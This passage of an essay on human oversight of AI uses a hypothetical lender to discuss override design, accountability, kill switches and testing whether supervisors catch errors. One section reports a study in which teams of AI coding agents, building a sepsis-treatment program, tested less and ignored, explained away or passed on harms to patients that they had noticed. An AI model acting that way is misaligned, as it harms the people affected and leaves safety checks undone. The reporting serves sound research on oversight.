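IMDA says that the company that deploys an agent and the people who oversee it remain accountable, and it suggests how to divide the work among leaders, product teams, security teams and users. The consulting firm PwC Singapore, for example, uses three agents to draft sections of internal reports. The project's owner is accountable for its responsible use, a risk team advises on controls, the developers monitor the agents, and staff must check each draft before anyone relies on it.

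Singapore's government announced the framework in January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026), and IMDA revised it in May after comments from more than 60 companies. The framework is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

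The lender could use IMDA's framework now, but it covers who should do which job in much more detail than how to investigate a failure across several suppliers. Solozobov's records would help with such an investigation. Tomašev and colleagues add that authority should shrink as it passes down the chain, which seems to me the most useful part of their proposal. Nobody has yet shown that these arrangements reduce harm when companies combine them.

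### When agents leave safety to one another

Tomašev and colleagues want agents to keep dividing a task until someone can verify each piece. That would help with the payslip, but the overall result can still be wrong even if every piece passes its check. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested whether teams of agents attend to the overall result as well as a single agent does.

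In one experiment, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. The researchers chose the figures so that no program could meet both targets. Either one agent did the whole job, or a project manager agent divided it among eight coding agents running on the same Claude model.

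Teams running on Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and no more than about 5 for the other two models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or even by testing the same team on a different job.

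The researchers suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had another AI model read the transcripts and check whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix the problem. Teams tested less, and their agents were more likely to ignore a problem they found, explain it away or treat it as someone else's responsibility. These differences accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task. They accounted for much less of it in the news task, where the link was consistent for only one model.

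A group chat, having agents review each other's work, and telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help. The best results came when the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system and one coder became the safety lead, with authority to change any file. The safety lead seems to have helped because one agent now tested and repaired the whole program. The document probably made the agents more cautious in their own parts of the program, but it did not increase testing.

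The two goals conflicted, so a team that missed more patients also saved more money. The study measures how far teams departed from a single agent's choice, which was not necessarily right, and it covers only Anthropic's models. Still, the result about personal responsibility is a useful warning to a lender tempted to tell all its agents and suppliers that "everyone is responsible". One agent with access to the whole application, and authority to hold it, could have compared the porter's payslip with his refusal. The head of credit would also have one place to look when something goes wrong.

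### Losing the skill to supervise

People who supervise agents may also lose their skills. The AI researchers Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that the design of agents causes this loss. Tomašev and colleagues, applying Bainbridge's point about fading skills to agents, argue that people who handle only the unusual cases lose the routine work that taught them to recognise one. IMDA adds that new staff often learn through the simple tasks that agents now do. An officer who joins the lender next year, for example, might never assess a payslip herself. IMDA also notes that a company may be unable to continue its work manually when its agents fail.

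One remedy is to give people some work that agents could do more cheaply. If the lender's officers assessed 20 applications a day from scratch, at ten minutes each, the work would take less than 5% of their checking time. The lender would also get 20 independent decisions a day to compare with the network's.

Others see supervision as its own skill. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a paper on agents in smaller companies, predicts that clerks will become "process reviewers" who deal with exceptions and quality. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt more often, which fits this view, although the rate does not show whether they interrupted at the right moments. Most of them could presumably program before they had an agent. It is harder to say whether someone can learn to supervise work she has never done, and the officer who joins next year would be a better test of that. *The Integrator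 Advantage* also warns of people who end up "formally responsible but practically powerless".

### Have organisations really moved away from hierarchy?

*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a paper on supply chains, describes a "progressive transfer of decision authority" from people to agents. The companies in IMDA's case studies have mostly been more cautious. Bank of Singapore uses agents to extract figures from customers' financial documents and draft memos on where their wealth came from, but the agents make no decisions about credit or accepting customers. X0PA, which sells recruitment software, leaves shortlisting and final selection to people. MSD sorts its agents into five levels of independence and is building automatic enforcement before it allows the higher levels. Dayos has given agents more authority, but mainly over requests such as password resets.

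These companies contributed to a government guide on responsible use, so they are probably more careful than most. Even so, their cases suggest that firms are distributing work much faster than they are distributing the formal right to make important decisions.

The change has been larger in programming, where Claude Code now decides for itself whether most commands are safe. This is the default for individuals and small teams, who can change it, while large business customers still have to choose it, according to Hyrax. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default.

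If officers approve nearly everything the network produces, real authority can still shift to the network without any change to the organisation chart. IMDA recommends tracking how often people override agents and how long they take to respond, but none of the four company cases above gives either figure. So for important decisions, the claim that organisations have moved from hierarchies to networks is largely unproven, as is the companies' assurance that people remain in charge.

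Even before companies used AI agents, the official hierarchy often only partly reflected who made decisions. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) describes a hypothetical company that lets an agent approve discounts and configures it from the official list of roles. The agent correctly blocks a new regional director who lacks permission. But it cannot recognise the person colleagues rely on for these decisions, because she has no formal authority. Such an agent could replace a working informal network with the official hierarchy.

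## Designing the three arrangements together

Suppose the lender bought its override button with the scoring model, added explanations in a later update, and decided who was responsible only after the first complaint. Each part might work by itself and still not fit the others. The explanation might describe the model's weights when the officer needs to know where the income figure came from, and the policy might make her answer for a cut-off she cannot change. To avoid this, the lender can design all three together, in this order:

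1. List the decisions that its systems make or shape.
2. Rate each one by how much harm a mistake does, whether the lender can undo it, and how long the decision can wait.
3. Choose a form of override that fits those ratings.
4. Work out what the supervisor must see in order to use it.
5. Make whoever controls each step accountable for that step.
6. Test whether the arrangement works.
7. Revise it when a test fails, or when the system, the staff or the workload changes.

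The order of these choices matters because each depends on earlier ones. An officer who approves individual refusals needs the documents in the file, while a manager who can stop the whole system needs the day's totals. Neither can fairly be held accountable for a decision until the lender has decided what they will see and can change.

### A loan refusal and an account freeze

The lender might also offer current accounts and use a second AI system to freeze any account that a thief appears to be emptying. The list of decisions should include freezes and refusals, and less visible decisions such as where to set the cut-off and which files an officer reads.

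A wrong refusal costs the applicant and the lender about €200 between them. The lender can reverse it unless the applicant has already borrowed elsewhere, and the decision can wait a day, but an account freeze has to be immediate. Suppose the system freezes 40 accounts a day, of which ten are under attack and 30 belong to customers doing nothing unusual. A thief takes €2,000 from each attacked account within minutes, and a customer wrongly locked out loses €10 an hour on average. If an officer had to approve each freeze and took 20 minutes, thieves would take €20,000 a day. If the system froze the accounts first and an officer reviewed them within 20 minutes, innocent customers would lose about €100 a day in total. If no officer reviewed the freezes for 15 hours, those customers would lose €4,500 a day.

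It therefore makes sense for officers to approve refusals before the letter goes out, but only for selected files, since reading every file can add errors. Officers could read the 200 least certain recommendations, any file with a warning sign such as a second payslip, and a small random sample. Other refused applicants would need a way to appeal, and the GDPR normally entitles them to human intervention if no officer considered their case. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from the body that coordinates national financial authorities, lists appeals against loan denials among six common forms of oversight.

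A fraud officer should be able to reverse an account freeze quickly, and the lender should have a switch that turns off the whole system in case a faulty update starts freezing hundreds of accounts. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that some members of this advisory group questioned whether kill switches could disrupt critical functions. Switching off the fraud system would leave every account open to thieves, so the switch should also start a simpler rule, such as delaying large payments to new recipients. The lender needs a way to release all the accounts frozen since the fault began, because stopping the system will not unfreeze them.

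The credit officer should see the income figure beside the payslips, and the source of the credit record with the details that matched. The fraud officer needs to see the suspicious payments, any new device, and a phone number the customer gave before the suspicious activity began, because a thief may have changed the current one. If she wrongly releases an account, the thief takes €2,000. If she wrongly leaves it frozen for another day, the customer loses €240. If those were her only options, she should release the account only if she thought the chance of theft was below about 11%, the point at which the expected losses are equal (0.107 × €2,000 ≈ 0.893 × €240). One freeze in four involves a real theft, so she will usually have to phone the customer before releasing an account.

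Each person can then answer for what they control. It would be unfair to blame the fraud officer for a customer locked out at 3 a.m. if the head of fraud had decided not to staff the night shift.

| | Loan refusal | Account freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The system recommends; an officer confirms selected refusals | The system, immediately |
| Who may override | The officer before the letter goes out; a senior officer on appeal | The fraud officer can release an account; the duty manager can stop the system |
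| What they see | Payslips beside the income figure; source of the credit record | Suspicious payments, new devices, an older phone number; total freezes per hour |
| Who answers | The officer for her checks; the head of credit for the cut-off and workload; the lender to the applicant | The fraud officer for prompt review; the head of fraud for staffing and shutdown; the lender to the customer |

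### Three layers of oversight

An officer who corrects the system's error when it overlooks a payslip helps one applicant, but somebody else has to find out how often the system makes this mistake and get it fixed. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a March 2026 paper by Susanne Gaube, Markus Langer, Tim Miller and colleagues, assigns these jobs to different layers of oversight. Real-time oversight corrects or halts single outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many outputs and can lead to retraining or redesign. Compliance oversight enforces the law and the company's contracts.

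People in every layer go through the same loop of monitoring the task, assessing the risk, deciding whether to act, and intervening. They can also pass a problem to another layer. At the lender, an officer corrects the income figure and reports the second payslip. An analyst finds 40 such reports in a month, searches the refusals that no officer read, and finds 25 more cases. She sends all files with two payslips to officers until the software firm fixes the fault. A compliance officer has the lender reopen the 25 refusals and uses the contract to hold the firm to a deadline. For freezes, the fraud officer works in real time, an analyst watches the hourly total, and a compliance officer checks whether the system locks out some nationalities more than others.

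The paper includes a template for writing all this down. The lender would begin with the task itself:

- **Task:** decide which applications to refuse, at the risk of refusing people who would repay.
- **AI system:** a scoring model that sometimes overlooks second payslips and confuses people with the same name.
- **People:** five credit officers who may grant a loan against the recommendation.
- **Organisation:** 1,000 applications a day, a cut-off set by the risk committee, and a head of credit to whom the officers report.

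It would then describe the goal, technology, staff, organisation and loop for each layer of oversight. The template also covers how the oversight itself could fail, which many organisations would probably not think to write down. For instance, the software that flags second payslips may miss photographed ones, and the analyst will see only the overrides that officers report.

Gaube and colleagues tried the template on four examples, including an AI system that scores recorded job interviews. Poor sound or an applicant's accent can cause transcription errors that lower the score. A hiring manager therefore gets a warning when a transcript looks unreliable, a technician compares scores between groups, and compliance officers judge whether reported problems are unfair. By filling in the template, they found that two overseers might each leave a problem for the other to handle.

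These exercises show that people can use the template, but nobody measured whether it prevented harm. A lender could complete every field and still give its officers only 2.4 minutes per file. The paper also acknowledges that real-time oversight may be infeasible for networks of agents, which may need limits built in before they start work.

### Testing the design

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check compliance with rules such as Article 14 of the AI Act. In the first, an auditor uses a checklist to check, for example, whether there is a stop button and whether supervisors have heard about automation bias. This is cheap, but a lender could tick every item even if its officers caught almost no bad outputs. The second is to test whether supervisors detect bad outputs and override them correctly.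 This requires people who know how to run experiments, the results may not apply in another workplace, and it is unclear how often to repeat the tests.

The paper suggests combining the two, for example by running an experiment when the checklist is inconclusive. It also warns that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass, since a company can always argue afterwards that it chose the best possible approach. The lender can guard against this by setting its pass marks before it sees the results. Four measurements would cover most of the design.

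If the lender plants ten wrong recommendations a day for 20 working days and officers reverse 120 of the 200, the catch rate is 60%, give or take about seven percentage points. The lender should break this figure down by type of error. Officers who catch 90% of misread payslips but only 30% of mistaken identities need better information about credit records much more than further training on payslips.

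**False override rate.** The lender must also plant recommendations that it knows are right and measure how often officers override them, because officers who suspect a test could raise their catch rate by overriding almost everything. These cases should depend on facts that the lender can verify, such as income and identity.

A drill can measure how long it takes to stop the fraud system. Suppose that during one, the system simulates freezing five accounts a minute. Staff take 12 minutes to notice, 10 to reach someone with the authority to stop it, and 1 to operate the switch, and freezes already in the queue continue for another 2. By then the system has frozen 125 accounts. An instant switch would have prevented five of those freezes, but letting the duty manager stop the system without permission would have prevented 50. The drill should continue until every customer has their account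 back.

**Reconstruction.** Someone who took no part in the decisions picks 20 past ones at random and tries to establish, for each, which version of the system ran, what data it received, what the officer saw and who could have changed the result. Even if all 20 can be reconstructed, other decisions may not be. If 13% of all decisions were impossible to reconstruct, a random sample of 20 would still include none of them about 6% of the time.

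The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of recommendations that officers change, but it proves little because it mixes good overrides with bad ones. It equals

*e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*,

where *e* is the system's error rate, *d* the catch rate and *f* the false override rate. With a 10% error rate, officers who catch 60% of errors and spoil 5% of right answers change 105 recommendations in 1,000. Officers who catch only 15% and spoil 10% also change 105. The careful team leaves 85 errors and the careless team leaves 175.

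The Financial Stability Board recommends investigating supervisors who approve everything, as well as overrides that suggest something is badly wrong with the system. A very low override rate or a sudden jump is a good reason to look more closely, but it would be a mistake to give officers a target rate.

### Conflicts between the parts

Strengthening one arrangement can weaken another. Penalties for mistaken overrides are meant to make officers careful, but they also discourage justified overrides. An officer who wants only to avoid penalties will override when

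*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*),

where *p* is her estimate of the chance that the system is wrong, *F* is the penalty she expects for a mistaken override and *M* the penalty she expects for missing an error. If *F* and *M* are equal, she overrides whenever she thinks the system is more likely wrong than right. But the lender finds out about a loan she should not have granted when the borrower defaults, and it rarely finds out about a good applicant she refused. If it discovers every mistaken override but only one missed error in ten, equal fines raise her threshold to 91%. She would then confirm a refusal that she thought was 90% likely to be wrong, even before any wider fear of blame.

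Abolishing penalties would protect an officer who lends to her friends. It would be better to judge officers mainly on planted cases, where the lender can see both kinds of mistake, and to judge real overrides by what the officer could have known at the time. The Financial Stability Board similarly suggests performance measures that reward the quality of oversight decisions.

Fuller explanations leave officers less time for checking. If each takes 30 seconds to read, reading them for all 1,000 applications takes more than eight hours a day, or a fifth of the five officers' time. Reading them for only the 200 selected files takes an hour and 40 minutes. An officer reviewing a freeze has even less time, because the customer may be waiting at a supermarket till. The lender should show the officer the three or four facts she can act on and let her click to see the rest.

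Logs can turn into surveillance of the officers who supervise the AI. To show that an officer considered a file, the lender might record how long it was open and which documents she viewed. Her manager could use the same log to rank officers by speed, which would punish the careful ones. Officers who know that a court values long viewing times may also leave files open without reading them. The lender could give managers only team averages and unlock individual records only for a complaint or an investigation. Data protection law covers officers as well as applicants, and in Germany a works council has a say over technology that monitors staff. An officer may also need her own log, since it could be the only proof that she had two minutes to decide and a misleading screen.

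### Justifying the system before anyone uses it

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green doubts that case-by-case review is worth relying on at all. Green argues, from evidence about how people interact with algorithms, that people cannot do what oversight policies expect of them. Green also argues that these policies create a false sense of security about flawed systems and let agencies and vendors shift accountability to junior staff.

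Green proposes "institutional oversight" instead. A government agency would have to write a report justifying its use of the algorithm, with evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. It could not use the algorithm until the report had passed public review and approval. If the lender faced such a rule, it would have to show before launch that its officers catch errors with this screen and this workload. At present, it can appoint the officers and launch the system without ever checking whether they do.

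This rightly puts the burden of proof on the organisation that chose the system, because it has the means to test the system and an applicant does not. Some institutions already halt deployment on their own initiative. The Financial Stability Board describes a bank that found substantial problems when it tested a machine-learning model, postponed further deployment and kept its existing non-AI model.

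Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, adds that many bad outcomes come from systems that work as designed. If the lender has set its model to maximise profit, an officer reading one file cannot see how that choice affects poorer applicants as a group. Santoro proposes that governments set limits on a system's goals, data and autonomy in advance, and require vendors to demonstrate those limits before winning a contract. Unlike Green, Santoro sees such limits as a way to make later oversight meaningful.

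Green's proposal is harder to apply to a private lender. A city can present an algorithm to the public, but it is unclear who would approve a lender's model, and publishing the details could help fraudsters. The AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a credit-scoring system goes on sale, but the provider does its own assessment. Approval also becomes outdated as models and customers change. An agency that files 50 reports a year may come to approve them as automatically as a tired officer approves refusals.

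### Making the whole firm answer

Financial regulators have also become more sceptical of having people review AI decisions one by one. In June 2026 Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that relying on a human in the loop for every action by an AI agent was "unlikely to be realistic" (Seers, 2026, for Reuters). A month earlier, regulators had warned that checking individual outputs is inadequate for managing the risks of generative AI, according to Risk.net's *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*. They wanted firms to assign responsibility for the integrity of the whole process, as firms would have done before adopting the technology.

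The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that participants from banks and insurers thought agentic AI challenged the idea of a human in the loop, and several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. These firms know their systems well, but they would also save money if regulators expected fewer people to check those systems.

If the whole firm is accountable, the lender cannot blame an officer for a cut-off that its risk committee chose, and it has a reason to fix faults that no officer could see. But the work may go undone because no particular person is responsible for it. The UK's Senior Managers Regime guards against this by making named managers answer for their areas. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* explains that the regime will stay unchanged after the regulator's 2026 review of AI in retail finance. The Financial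 Stability Board also holds that institutions and individuals remain ultimately accountable even when machines do most of the monitoring.

The regulators still support override, but the Bank of England objects to having a person approve every step. According to Seers, the Bank is considering circuit breakers or kill switches that could limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* describes a similar expectation in the Mills Review, that people will gradually move from doing tasks to setting limits, granting permissions and overseeing outcomes.

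### Authority that grows and shrinks

A lender does not have to decide once and for all how much to trust a system. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes adjusting a system's authority as evidence about it changes. The organisation keeps a trusted older method running alongside the AI and combines the two:

final decision = *α* × AI recommendation + (1 − *α*) × reference recommendation.

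The weight *α* runs from 0, where the organisation ignores the AI, to 1, where it follows the AI completely. If the AI suggests an interest rate of 9%, the old scorecard suggests 13% and *α* is 0.25, the customer pays 12%.

The weight depends on how reliable the AI has proved in validation, and on a risk measure that combines how uncertain the organisation is about current conditions, how abruptly its view has changed, and how serious a mistake would be. Dixon does not set the weight by the AI's stated confidence alone, because a model can report high confidence and still be wrong. The method also considers how giving the AI more authority today affects what the organisation can learn about it later.

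In simulations, Dixon compared this adaptive policy with five simpler ones, including a fixed weight and a confidence threshold. The adaptive policy scored best when the AI was fragile, improving or consistently good. When the AI was persistently poor, a simpler rule that quickly switched back to the reference method did better. The scores measured how well each policy met the governance goals in Dixon's own model, which the adaptive policy was designed to optimise, so they do not show that a real lender would make fewer mistakes.

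A lender can't partly refuse a loan or partly freeze an account, but it could vary which cases the system decides alone, starting with loans up to €2,000 and raising the limit as the system's record improves. To be 95% confident that the system's error rate is below 2%, the lender would need to check 149 randomly chosen decisions and find no mistakes. The Financial Stability Board recommends a similar but simpler approach, with triggers set in advance for moving from one kind of oversight to another.

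The main difficulty is that the system's record arrives late. Borrowers may take a year to default, so the system could keep authority it earned in a better economy. The lender should therefore cut authority at the first warning and restore it slowly. Freezes are easier to judge, because a phone call to the customer often shows within the hour whether the system was right.

### The case for keeping individual override

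Defenders of individual override can reply that reviews before launch address only the problems people have anticipated. In Allegheny County, call workers were less likely to follow the child-welfare tool when its score was wrong, and no report written before launch could have listed those cases. Gaube and colleagues note in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that people in many fields regard human oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard, which matters most when earlier safeguards have failed.

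They can also point out that a person harmed by a decision needs somebody who can change the outcome that day. Holding the whole firm accountable may lead to a fine in two years, but a customer with a frozen account has to buy food this evening, and a fraud officer can release the money after one phone call.

Overrides also give the institution information. The analyst learned about second payslips because officers kept correcting them, and without those corrections she might have seen only a normal refusal rate. Adaptive delegation needs these officers too, because a lender can take authority away from its system only if somebody still knows how to do the work.

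Green could answer that these replies describe oversight at its best, while many supervisors have too little time, poor information and good reasons to agree with the machine. That is a fair objection to many existing arrangements, but it does not show that better ones must fail. In the Wisconsin trial, the judge made better bail decisions than the tool would have made alone. The defenders' case therefore depends on the kind of evidence Green wants institutions to produce before they start. If the lender plants errors and its officers catch one in ten, it should improve their screens and workload or let the system decide less. Until then, it should not describe their signatures as a safeguard.
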